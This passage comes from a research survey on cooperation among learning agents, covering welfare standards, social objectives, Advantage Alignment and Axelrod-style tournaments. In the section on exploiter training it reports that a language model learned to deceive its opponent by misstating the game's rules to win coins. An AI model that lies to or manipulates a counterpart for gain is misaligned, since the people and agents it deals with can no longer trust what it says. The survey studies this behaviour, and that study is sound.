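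In a game with $N$ actions, the cost of imperfect imitation, as an average per round with payoffs between 0 and 1, is at most

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,\tilde T\log K}{K}\right\}.$$

The rest of the bound on altruistic regret comes from the errors that the consistency and compatibility conditions permit. Unlike in pure imitation, the exponent contains the imitation period $\tilde T$ rather than the length of the whole game. With two actions and five rounds of imitation, about three million records bring the imitation term down to 0.1. By the same formula, imitating all of a 100-round game equally well would take more than $10^{60}$ records. Three million games is still a lot to watch, and imitating only the first five rounds works only if members already do well with each other by then.

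Altruistic regret also doesn't count the agent's own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with a defector gives its partner 5 points a round, when the benchmark is only 1, so it gets a perfect score even though it earns nothing. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues intend the measure for an assistant whose job is to help its partner. They expect that what is good for the partner will usually be good for the agent too, but in a social dilemma it often isn't.

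These bounds all concern the worst partner that an assumption allows, whereas practical tests with unfamiliar partners, such as Melting Pot, use a selection of partners. *ConventionPlay* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from such a test. Its agent probes whether a partner will move to a more valuable convention, then commits to one. It scored 10 to 50 percent more than other methods with partners that adapted, and 0 to 5 percent less with partners that kept to one convention. When all conventions were equally valuable, it did about as well as the other methods. Probing is attractive in these games because some conventions are simply better than others, but in other games players often have reason to prefer different conventions.

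### When cooperators disagree about what is fair

Two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Each gets something only if they go together:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies separately train agents to play this game fairly. One company wants the highest total payoff, so its agent chooses Bach, which gives a total of 5 instead of 4. The other wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible, so its agent chooses Stravinsky, where that player gets 2 instead of 1. When these agents meet, they go to different concerts and get nothing. By choosing at random with suitable probabilities, each could have guaranteed itself its security level, an average payoff of 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2.

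The agents can fail in this way without being selfish. Both standards are impartial, because neither depends on which player is which. If player 1's agent aims for equality and player 2's agent maximises the total, each chooses the concert that the other player prefers, and both still get 0.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, working draft, 2021) studies games like this one. In a *mixed-motive coordination problem*, different welfare standards select different equilibria, and both players can lose if they play their parts in different equilibria. A third common standard, maximising the product of the two payoffs, selects alternating between the concerts, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

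The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem because mutual cooperation is the best outcome by all these standards. Symmetry can also help: if each player got 3 at its favourite concert and 2 at the other, choosing the concert with a coin toss that both can see would satisfy every impartial standard. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) explains that when payoffs are asymmetric, reasonable standards can lead to different outcomes.

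The working draft tested two methods on a repeated version of the concert game. One was approximate Markov tit-for-tat, with a cooperative policy trained to maximise either the total payoff or the total minus a penalty for inequality. The other was LOLA, which doesn't use an explicit welfare standard. The researchers paired agents from the same training run and also agents from different runs, a test called *cross-play*. The average payoffs were:

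| Agents | Same training run | Different training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, both maximising the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalising inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | Not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |

Agents with the same explicit standard did well together even if they had trained separately. LOLA agents often failed because each run settled on its own solution, either always going to the same concert or alternating between the two. In cross-play, they earned about their security levels, so they gained almost nothing from learning to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, LOLA agents from different runs cooperated without difficulty. A test that uses only the Prisoner's Dilemma, or only agents that trained together, would miss this failure.

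The concert game isn't a social dilemma, since nobody gains by going alone. To combine the two problems, the later paper modified the Coin Game. Both players can collect a "cooperation coin" by stepping on it together, but it is worth more to one of them. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". Always sharing the cooperation coin gives the highest total, but under an egalitarian standard the disadvantaged player may sometimes take the disagreement coin instead. A tit-for-tat agent that maximised the total could mistake this for defection and punish it. Pairs of agents with different standards again did much worse than pairs with the same one.

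### Who gives way?

The simplest remedy is for the designers to agree on a standard before training. Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat also relies on such an agreement. Stastny and colleagues expect agreement to be easy in small games but impractical for complex systems, where designers would have to specify far more than the name of a standard to agree fully.

Designers could instead train an agent to accept several standards. In the draft's proposal, the agents announce which standards they accept before they play. If their lists overlap, they pick a shared standard at random. If not, each falls back on a default policy. Suppose player 1 can either insist on the highest total or accept both standards, and player 2 can either insist on equality or accept both. In the concert game, the average payoffs are:

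| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on the total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two flexible agents always coordinate, but if one player is flexible, the other can gain by insisting. Player 1 would get 4 instead of 3, and player 2 would get 2 instead of 1.5. If both insist, both get nothing. The payoffs have the same structure as Chicken, so the agents now disagree about who should be flexible instead of about concerts. If the players had no conflicting preferences, neither would lose anything by accepting both options.

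An inability to compromise can be an advantage. Stastny and colleagues take an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a buyer's agent has authority to pay at most \$16,000 for a house. If the seller knows this and hasn't made a commitment, the buyer gets the house for \$16,000. But if the seller has already committed to accepting no less than \$19,000, there is no sale. A trained agent's policy can be a similar commitment, and two companies may each make one without knowing about the other's.

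The later paper tested agents that accept several standards without announcing them. Before punishing its partner, such an agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another standard on its list. If it does, the agent draws a new standard from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Two agents that each choose between the same two standards with equal probability will mismatch once on average before they agree. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had no standard in common. In the modified Coin Game, cross-play improved significantly when at least one agent accepted several standards.

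This flexibility has the same drawback as before. An agent that accepts both standards will end up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. It could protect itself by choosing its preferred standard more often, but then it would take longer to agree with partners who prefer the other. Even the random choice can cause a dispute, because the players may want different odds.

The method also needs a list of standards written in advance. To check its partner's behaviour, the agent must know both players' rewards and have an accurate model of the game. Stastny and colleagues point out that separately developed systems may lack this shared knowledge, and that people have reasons to misstate their preferences. Even two agents with the same standard of fairness could then disagree about which outcome satisfies it.

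## Should cooperation be written into the agent's objective?

In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate because their designers had given them different standards of fairness. A designer could leave such standards out and have the agent maximise only its own payoff. Researchers have tried three main approaches:

- *Own payoff*: the agent is a naive learner, which maximises its own payoff with standard reinforcement learning.
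- *Social objective*: the agent maximises a quantity that also depends on its partners' payoffs, such as the sum.
- *Own payoff with shaping*: the agent maximises its own payoff, but the training rule takes partners' reactions into account.

An agent's training objective can differ from its designer's goal. A designer who only wants the agent to earn a lot may still prefer to train it on a social objective, if agents trained that way earn more.

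### One language model, three objectives

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained the same small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, in all three ways. They used two bargaining games and a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they called the moves A and B and left out the game's name so that the model couldn't just repeat what it had learned about the game in earlier training.

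In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both simultaneously propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to their proposals. Both players see all hands and proposals before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied.

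If both players report their hands honestly and leave all the coins to the winner, the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. Each wins half the time, so each averages 50. If both always claim ten coins, each gets five, worth either 50 or 5, for an average of 27.5. If only one of them is greedy, it averages 52.5 and the honest player 25. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the temptation is small. Greed raises a player's average by 2.5 a round and lowers its partner's by 25. Cooperating with a grim-trigger partner would be worthwhile as long as the next round counts for at least a tenth as much as the present one.

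Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own payoffs, and every one ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models at first earned more than constant defectors do, then drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands truthfully but still claimed all the coins. Heavy discounting of later rounds can't explain this, because the training gave each round 96 percent of the weight of the one before. The researchers also saw no difference when they made the game length random, which suggests that the fixed length of ten rounds wasn't the cause either.

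The three kinds of agent earned these averages per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff and own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Sum of payoffs and sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Sum of payoffs and own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Advantage Alignment and own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
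| Advantage Alignment and sum of payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

Agents trained on the sum did almost perfectly with each other, but with a greedy partner they earned less than the 25 that honest play would have brought them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method, gave up some of the gains from cooperation with each other but lost only slightly to greedy partners.

Being exploited isn't obviously a mistake if the goal is to maximize welfare. An agent trained to maximize the sum of payoffs earned a combined total of 68.1 with a greedy partner, compared with 56.2 when the greedy agent was paired with Advantage Alignment. If the partner will never change, an agent that cares equally about both payoffs should keep giving coins to whoever values them more. But a partner may still be learning, and this agent gives it no reason to learn anything other than greedy behavior.

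### How Advantage Alignment works

An action's *advantage* is how much more a player can expect to earn after taking it than it earns on average from the same situation. Standard training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage, $A^1_t$, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k.$$

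Here $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage in the same round, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum is over the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones. If the agent has done well lately, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that help the partner. A negative sum favours actions that hurt the partner.

For example, take $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose a generous action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the sum is $0.9\times2=1.8$, and the action's weight is

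$$-1+0.9\times2\times1.8=2.24.$$

Training makes the generous action more likely, even though it lowers the agent's own reward. If the earlier advantage was −2, the weight is −4.24, and training makes the action much less likely.

The formula assumes that the partner chooses an action more often the more reward it expects from it. If the partner's last move helped the agent, rewarding the partner now makes that move more valuable to the partner, who will then make it more often. LOLA uses the same kind of reasoning, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for a language model. Advantage Alignment needs only the two players' advantages, so it requires the partner's rewards during training, but the trained agent plays without seeing them.

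With $\beta=0$, the method is ordinary own-payoff training, and every run ended in greedy play. If $\beta$ is too large, an agent can increase the added term by making its own advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

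The resulting agents behaved much like tit-for-tat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with cooperators, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. In Split No-Comm, a bargaining game without messages in which both players know what each item is worth to the other, they earned 109.8 with copies of themselves, about 86 percent of the maximum. Two greedy players earned 82.5 each. When paired with a greedy player, the agents earned 82.0 and their partner earned 86.5, while an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 and its greedy partner earned 141.7.

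The agents took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperators' 102.7. This would be a fault by Axelrod's advice, but targeted optimality would require the agents to exploit the cooperators more. The cooperators still earned more than greedy players earn when they play each other.

### Training a learner to exploit the agent

Piche and colleagues also ran the exploiter test that Lerer and Peysakhovich had used, in which a new learner trains against a frozen agent. The first frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model much larger than the learner. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and the other player should ask for less. GPT-OSS accepted this, and in one example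 its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and not with whether the other player might be lying. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, the learner also found ways to exploit its opponent.

Learners trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate because they could not get more reward by being greedy. This agrees with Lerer and Peysakhovich's result for approximate Markov tit-for-tat, but the Advantage Alignment agents had learned to reciprocate and could talk.

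The comparison favours Advantage Alignment, though, because its agents had trained on the game for a long time, whereas GPT-OSS had not trained on it at all and ran on its lowest reasoning setting. The test shows that a capable model isn't automatically hard to exploit, but it doesn't show how GPT-OSS would do after similar training. Telling the untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat produced roughly that behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not reliable cooperation in the bargaining games.

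Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs produced greedy agents. If those two earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46 with copies of themselves, so the overall average of 41.6 combines runs that cooperated well with runs that failed completely. The failed runs also produced text that no longer followed the required format. When the researchers applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another open model with 7 billion parameters, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed answers. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so better ones may exist, but another team has also failed to reproduce Advantage Alignment.

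Two other parts of the training mattered in particular games. One was playing half the games against older versions of the agent. Without this, agents in Split No-Comm earned 83, the greedy level, instead of 111. The other was estimating advantages by comparing games with the same random draws, so that any difference in reward came from the players' choices. Without this, agents in Trust-and-Split earned 27 instead of 41.

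### Caring about the partner's payoff

The sum of payoffs is only the simplest social objective. Early work on others often used Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave agents the objective

$$u=(1-w)\,r_{\text{self}}+w\,r_{\text{other}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on the partner's payoff.

In one version of the Stag Hunt, each player gets 3 if both hunt stag and 1 if both play safe. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. A selfish agent hunts stag only if it thinks its partner will do so with probability at least 1/2. An agent with $w=1/2$ values joint hunting at 3 and every other outcome at 1, so it never does worse by hunting than by playing safe. Its partner, even if selfish, soon learns to expect it to hunt and hunts too.

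Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in such two-player games, learning settles only on joint hunting if one player is sufficiently prosocial. That player also earns more in the long run, so a designer could have purely selfish reasons for making an agent prosocial. With five players, a single prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could help a great deal. But several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference when all the players were connected to each other, or when the group's success depended on whoever made the least effort.

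The same objective works less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent with $w=1/2$ cooperates even with a defector, like any agent that maximises the total. Lowering the weight doesn't produce reciprocity. An agent needs a weight of at least 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator but only 0.2 to cooperate with a defector, because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4. An agent with a weight of 0.3 would therefore defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors.

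### Caring about fairness

*Inequity aversion* has a different effect. In the model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a player dislikes both having less than others and having more. With two players, the usual formula is

$$u=r_{\text{self}}-\lambda\max(r_{\text{other}}-r_{\text{self}},0)-\mu\max(r_{\text{self}}-r_{\text{other}},0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the dislike of being behind and $\mu$ the dislike of being ahead. Hughes and colleagues adapted this idea to Markov games.

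In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is now worth $5-5\mu$, so the agent cooperates with a cooperator if $\mu$ is at least 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth $-5\lambda$, which is always less than the 1 from mutual defection. The agent therefore treats cooperators and defectors differently, even though nobody programmed it to reciprocate. However, two such agents are now in a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Mutual defection gives both agents the same payoff, so this objective gives them no reason to leave it.

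*Proportional fairness* also takes account of how large the payoffs are. It comes from telecommunications, where engineers used it to share network capacity. An allocation is proportionally fair if, for any alternative, the percentage gains and losses of all the parties add up to zero or less. This is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, and therefore their product. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, used the objective

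$$u=\log r_{\text{self}}+w\log r_{\text{other}}$$

and showed that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma if

$$w\ge\frac{\log T-\log R}{\log R-\log S}.$$

Logarithms require positive payoffs, so the payoff of 0 for being exploited has to be raised, and the agent's behavior depends on the size of the increase. If every payoff rises by 1, the agent cooperates with a cooperator when $w$ is at least 0.29 and with a defector when it is at least 0.63. An agent with $w=0.5$ then behaves like a conditional cooperator. If every payoff rises by 10, the two thresholds become 0.55 and 0.31, and the same agent exploits cooperators and cooperates with defectors. Adding a constant to all payoffs would not change a selfish agent's choices.

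Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism and fairness in one formula:

$$u=\big((1-w)\,r_{\text{self}}^{\rho}+w\,r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

When $\rho=1$, the formula is Peysakhovich and Lerer's weighted average, and as $\rho$ falls, inequality matters more. With $w=\rho=1/2$, for example, payoffs of 9 and 1 have a value of 4, while payoffs of 5 and 5 have a value of 5. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the formula approaches a weighted product, which ranks outcomes by the same kind of rule as proportional fairness. Wei and colleagues apply the formula to each agent's total future reward because agents in a Markov game rarely earn their rewards at the same moment.

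The next table gives the better move in a single round for an agent with each objective, using the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. For the combined objective, it uses the values of $w$ and $\rho$ that Wei and colleagues used in their two games.

| Objective | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect | Defect |
| Weighted average, $w=0.3$ | Defect | Cooperate |
| Weighted average, $w=0.5$ | Cooperate | Cooperate |
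| Inequity aversion, $\mu=0.5$ | Cooperate | Defect |
| Proportional fairness, $w=0.5$, payoffs raised by 1 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Proportional fairness, $w=0.5$, payoffs raised by 10 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Altruism and fairness, $w=0.7$, $\rho=0.2$ | Cooperate | Defect |
| Altruism and fairness, $w=0.7$, $\rho=0.6$ | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Whether a social objective protects an agent from a partner that doesn't share it depends on parameter values that designers usually choose for other reasons. Wei and colleagues, for instance, searched for values that worked well when both agents had the same objective.

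### Social objectives in Cleanup

In Cleanup, training agents on a fairness objective can raise the group's total and make individual shares more equal. Xu and colleagues trained seven agents with separate networks. With proportional fairness at full weight ($w=1$), the group eventually collected about 120 apples per episode, and each agent got a similar share. When the objective was the sum of rewards, the group collected about 40, and two agents did all the harvesting while the other five cleaned or did nothing.

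The agents trained to maximise the total thus achieved a much lower total. The difficulty is in learning rather than in the goal itself, since no behaviour can beat the one that maximises the total. When seven agents all receive the same reward, most of what an agent receives has nothing to do with its own actions, and it can't easily tell which of its actions helped. Proportional fairness reduces this noise because it divides each player's contribution by what that player already expects to earn. A separate comparison of weights fits this explanation, since full weight on the others' payoffs gave the worst results and a weight of 0.7 gave the best. However, the episodes lasted only 100 steps, and Xu and colleagues say that apples were too plentiful to create much of a conflict.

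Wei and colleagues used two agents and made cleaning fail half the time, so that one cleaner could hardly keep up. Over ten training runs, the results were:

| Objective | Apples per step for the pair, less penalties | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |

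With the average as the objective, one agent cleaned and the other collected apples. This division of labour may also give the highest total in CleanUp-Lite, but here it was a poor solution because both agents needed to clean. Inequity-averse agents shared the apples more evenly but did little extra cleaning. When Wei and colleagues varied the two parts of their objective separately, more altruism led to more cleaning, while more concern for fairness spread the cleaning more evenly. Extreme altruism made the division very unequal again.

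Neither experiment included a partner with a different objective. Agents in Wei and colleagues' version of Cleanup could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50, but they quickly learned not to, and the researchers list the failure to punish free riders as a limitation. A selfish newcomer could probably collect apples among these agents without cleaning.

### A fair learner with a selfish partner

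McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, tested a social objective with selfish partners. They used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Each learner's strategy depends on the previous round. The learner occasionally considers a small random change to this strategy and adopts it if it does better on the learner's objective.

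When both learners were selfish and started from random strategies, only about 6 percent of runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. If both started by always defecting, they never moved away from mutual defection.

The alternative learner has two objectives, which are to raise the total payoff and to reduce the difference between the players' payoffs. Each time it considers a change, it picks the total with probability

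$$\omega=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\pi_1-\pi_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and otherwise picks fairness. Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the players' current average payoffs, and $\sigma$ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With $\sigma=0.1$, it picks the total every time if the payoffs are equal, 61 percent of the time if they differ by 0.1, and only 1 percent of the time if they differ by 0.3.

Suppose this fair learner and a selfish one both begin by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner looks for a higher total and begins to cooperate a little. This benefits the selfish learner, and as the gap between their payoffs grows, the fair learner accepts only changes that narrow it, such as cooperating less after its partner has defected. Once its cooperation depends enough on what its partner does, cooperating becomes the selfish learner's best response, so the selfish learner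 begins to cooperate too. Almost all runs ended with both cooperating, even when cooperation brought only small gains.

The objective needs both the total payoff and fairness. A learner trained only to maximize the total usually cooperated unconditionally and let its partner exploit it, like the language models trained on the sum. One trained only for fairness got equal but low payoffs, as the analysis of inequity aversion suggests. Training for fairness and the learner's own payoff worked no better than training for its own payoff alone.

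Unlike LOLA, the method doesn't require the learner to know how its partner learns. The learner only needs to know whether a change would raise the total or narrow the gap, which still requires knowing something about its partner's payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues adjusted $\sigma$ for each game, but they got similar results with a single value.

### Is selfish learning stable?

If the fair learner earns more than a selfish one would in its place, people or organisations that copy successful methods should eventually adopt it. McAvoy and colleagues modelled this with a population in which learning rules that earn more than average become more common. The result depended on how long the players had to learn before anyone compared their earnings:

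- With fewer than about 20 opportunities to change strategy, selfish learning won, because the fair learner was still paying for its early generosity.
- With somewhat more, whichever rule was already common enough won.
- After about 60, the fair learners took over from any starting point. In simulations with fully trained learners they spread from a starting share of one in a thousand.

A selfish learner never earned less than the fair learner it was paired with, but selfish learners could still die out because they did badly with each other. Generous strategies displace extortionate ones for the same reason.

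Selfish learning is stable in some games. In some versions of Chicken, and in games like the choice between two concerts, the total payoff is highest when the players do different things. Selfish learners tend to find such outcomes unaided, though one of them may always get the higher payoff. Fair learners take turns instead, which is fairer but doesn't raise average earnings above those of selfish learners. In Stag Hunt, fair learners can get stuck playing safe, because that outcome is already fair and neither can raise the total alone.

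People seem to care about fairness in a similar way. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants played 60 rounds against a program without knowing it was a program. Some faced an extortionate strategy and others a generous one. In both cases, cooperating more earned the participant a third of a cent for each cent it earned the program. Both groups cooperated in about 31 percent of the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, participants cooperated 85 percent of the time with the generous program but only 33 percent with the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer. A selfish learner would have cooperated with both programs, so the participants facing the extortionate one gave up money rather than accept an unequal division.

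Evolution could also change how accurately selfish learners pursue their own payoffs. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied learners that differ in noise, meaning how weakly they respond to differences in payoff. In Prisoner's Dilemmas, evolution often favours ever less noise, which makes the population defect more. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, some noise can persist. According to the AlphaGalileo research news release *When ‘sloppy’ decisions are actually smart*, a population playing coordination games can split into learners that are highly sensitive to payoffs and others that are less sensitive.

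These findings are consistent because the two studies let different things evolve. If learners can change only their accuracy, each gains by becoming a better optimiser, and the group drifts towards defection. An alternative can displace selfish learning only if it leads a selfish partner to cooperate and is present in the population from the start.

### When caring about the future is enough

Under some conditions, ordinary selfish learners can sustain cooperation without any social objective or shaping. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out several such conditions for games in which cooperating costs $c$ and gives the partner $b$. Their learners estimate the long-run reward of each action and usually choose the one with the highest estimate, but occasionally try another. Geng and colleagues proved that a pattern of behaviour is stable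 if every action in it earns the agent strictly more in the long run than the alternatives.

With a memory of one round, two cooperative patterns can meet this test. One is grim trigger, which is stable if the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds $c/b$, though it breaks down when agents are very patient and rarely experiment. The other, *win-stay, lose-shift*, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones. A player that defects against it gains $b$, gets nothing in the next round while both defect, and then returns to mutual cooperation. Over these two rounds, steady cooperation is worth more if

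$$(b-c)(1+\gamma)>b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\gamma>\frac{c}{b-c}.$$

With $b=5$ and $c=1$, win-stay, lose-shift is stable if the discount factor is above 1/4. With $b=2$ and $c=1$, the values McAvoy and colleagues used, the discount factor would have to exceed 1, so win-stay, lose-shift isn't stable however patient the agents are. The same is true for payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Over two rounds, cheating brings 5 and then 1, and steady cooperation brings 3 each time. Both total 6 before discounting, but the cheater gets more of it early. Tit-for-tat isn't a stable result of this kind of learning. A patient agent with a tit-for-tat partner does just as well by always cooperating, so nothing keeps it from becoming an unconditional cooperator.

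Learners may not reach a stable cooperative strategy, because constant defection is stable too. Yet in simulations with $b=5$, $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.999$, agents that started out defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Geng and colleagues attribute this to chance. Each agent learns from a limited sample of games, so its estimates fluctuate, and cooperation sometimes looks better long enough to take hold. Larger samples make this switch rarer. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) had already linked cooperation between selfish learners to these fluctuations, as well as to patience, little experimentation and slow learning.

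This may help reconcile these results with those from the greedy language models. The language models were patient, but win-stay, lose-shift is never stable under the payoffs in their Prisoner's Dilemma. The models could in principle have learned longer punishments, which would make cooperation stable, but a selfish learner has no particular reason to discover them before its partner starts defecting.

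The environment can also do some of the work. Geng and colleagues consider a game with a productive state, where cooperation gives the partner $b_A$, and a degraded state, where it gives only $b_B$. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Cooperating in both states is then stable if

$$\gamma>\frac{c}{b_A-b_B}.$$

With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 1/3. The agents cooperate without having to remember what their partners did, because defecting damages a resource they will want themselves. Reputation can also replace repeated meetings. If players see a stranger's reputation with probability $q$, cooperating only with those in good standing can be stable when $\gamma q>c/b$.

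Larger groups weaken all these incentives. In the group version of the two-state game, the players' contributions are multiplied by $r_A$ in the productive state and $r_B$ in the degraded one, then shared equally among all $k$ members. The chance of degradation is the fraction of members who defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Provided that $\gamma(r_A-r_B)$ is at least 1, steady cooperation is stable only if

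$$k<r_A+\gamma(r_A-r_B).$$

With the multipliers Geng and colleagues simulated (2.8 and 1.2), even agents that value the future almost as much as the present can sustain cooperation only in groups of four or fewer.

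## How are such agents tested, and what do the scores reward?

Geng and colleagues could prove which patterns of behaviour are stable because their learners remember a single round and choose between two moves. For most trained agents nobody can do this, so researchers let the agents play and compare the points they earn. The points depend on the partners, which researchers choose in three main ways:

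- *Self-play* pairs an agent with copies of itself. It shows what would happen if many people used the same agent, but an agent that always cooperates gets a perfect score. A good result also doesn't show that the agent can work with others, since agents with incompatible standards of fairness fail only in cross-play.
- A *round-robin tournament* pairs every entrant with every other and usually ranks them by average payoff. The entrants determine how many exploiters, victims and reciprocators there are.
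- A *held-out test* uses partners that neither the agent nor its designers have seen. This makes it harder to tune the agent to its partners, but somebody still has to build the partners and decide whose payoffs count.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reported a tournament whose entrants came mainly from game theory. Fourteen programs and a random player each played all the others and a copy of themselves, in games of 200 rounds. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Axelrod ran the tournament five times to make the scores more reliable.

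Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament with an average of 504 points a game. In ten of its fifteen pairings it scored between 595 and 600, and 600 is the score for 200 rounds of mutual cooperation. It never outscored an opponent, so it would have come last if Axelrod had ranked the programs by pairings won. The runner-up, which averaged 500 points, outscored 11 of its opponents.

Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament. The code for its 63 strategies survives, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports the first systematic attempt to reproduce the results by running the original programs.

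*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) tested 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments under a much wider range of conditions. Some tournaments included noise, and in some the game could end at any round. In a summary under the same title, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology reports that strategies that excelled under Axelrod's conditions often failed against more varied opponents. The winners were nice and reciprocal, as Axelrod had advised, but also clever, adaptable and slightly envious, although he had warned against envy.

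A tournament can also reward something its organisers did not intend. A 20th-anniversary tournament in 2004 had 233 entries, and a team from Southampton University won it with programs that worked together. When a tournament ranks programs individually, teamwork can help one of them win even if it lowers the team's total. If one member always cooperates while another exploits it, the exploiter gets 5 points a round, and its partner's score does not count against it. Critics objected that the prisoners in the original story cannot communicate.

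### A tournament of learning rules

Lee and colleagues held tournaments in which nearly all the entrants kept learning as they played. The policy of their own entrant, DUOS, consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. After every 20-round match, a small neural network updates these probabilities based on how often each situation arose, what the partner did and what DUOS earned. The network has no access to the partner's payoffs, policy or way of learning.

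The researchers trained the update rule by adding random noise to the policy changes it made over 100 matches, then adjusting the rule to favour changes that led to higher payoffs later. In the tournament, the rule stayed fixed and only the policy changed.

When DUOS trained with copies of itself, the researchers rewarded each copy with the average of the two payoffs, so neither gained by exploiting the other. Its training objective was therefore social with copies and selfish with other agents.

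Most of the other entrants were shaping methods. M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that relies on past moves, and POLA is a refinement of LOLA. COALA-PG is the researchers' reconstruction of Meulemans and colleagues' method. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, DUOS and its partners averaged the following per round over 50 matches:

| Partner | DUOS | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
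| M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| COALA-PG | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
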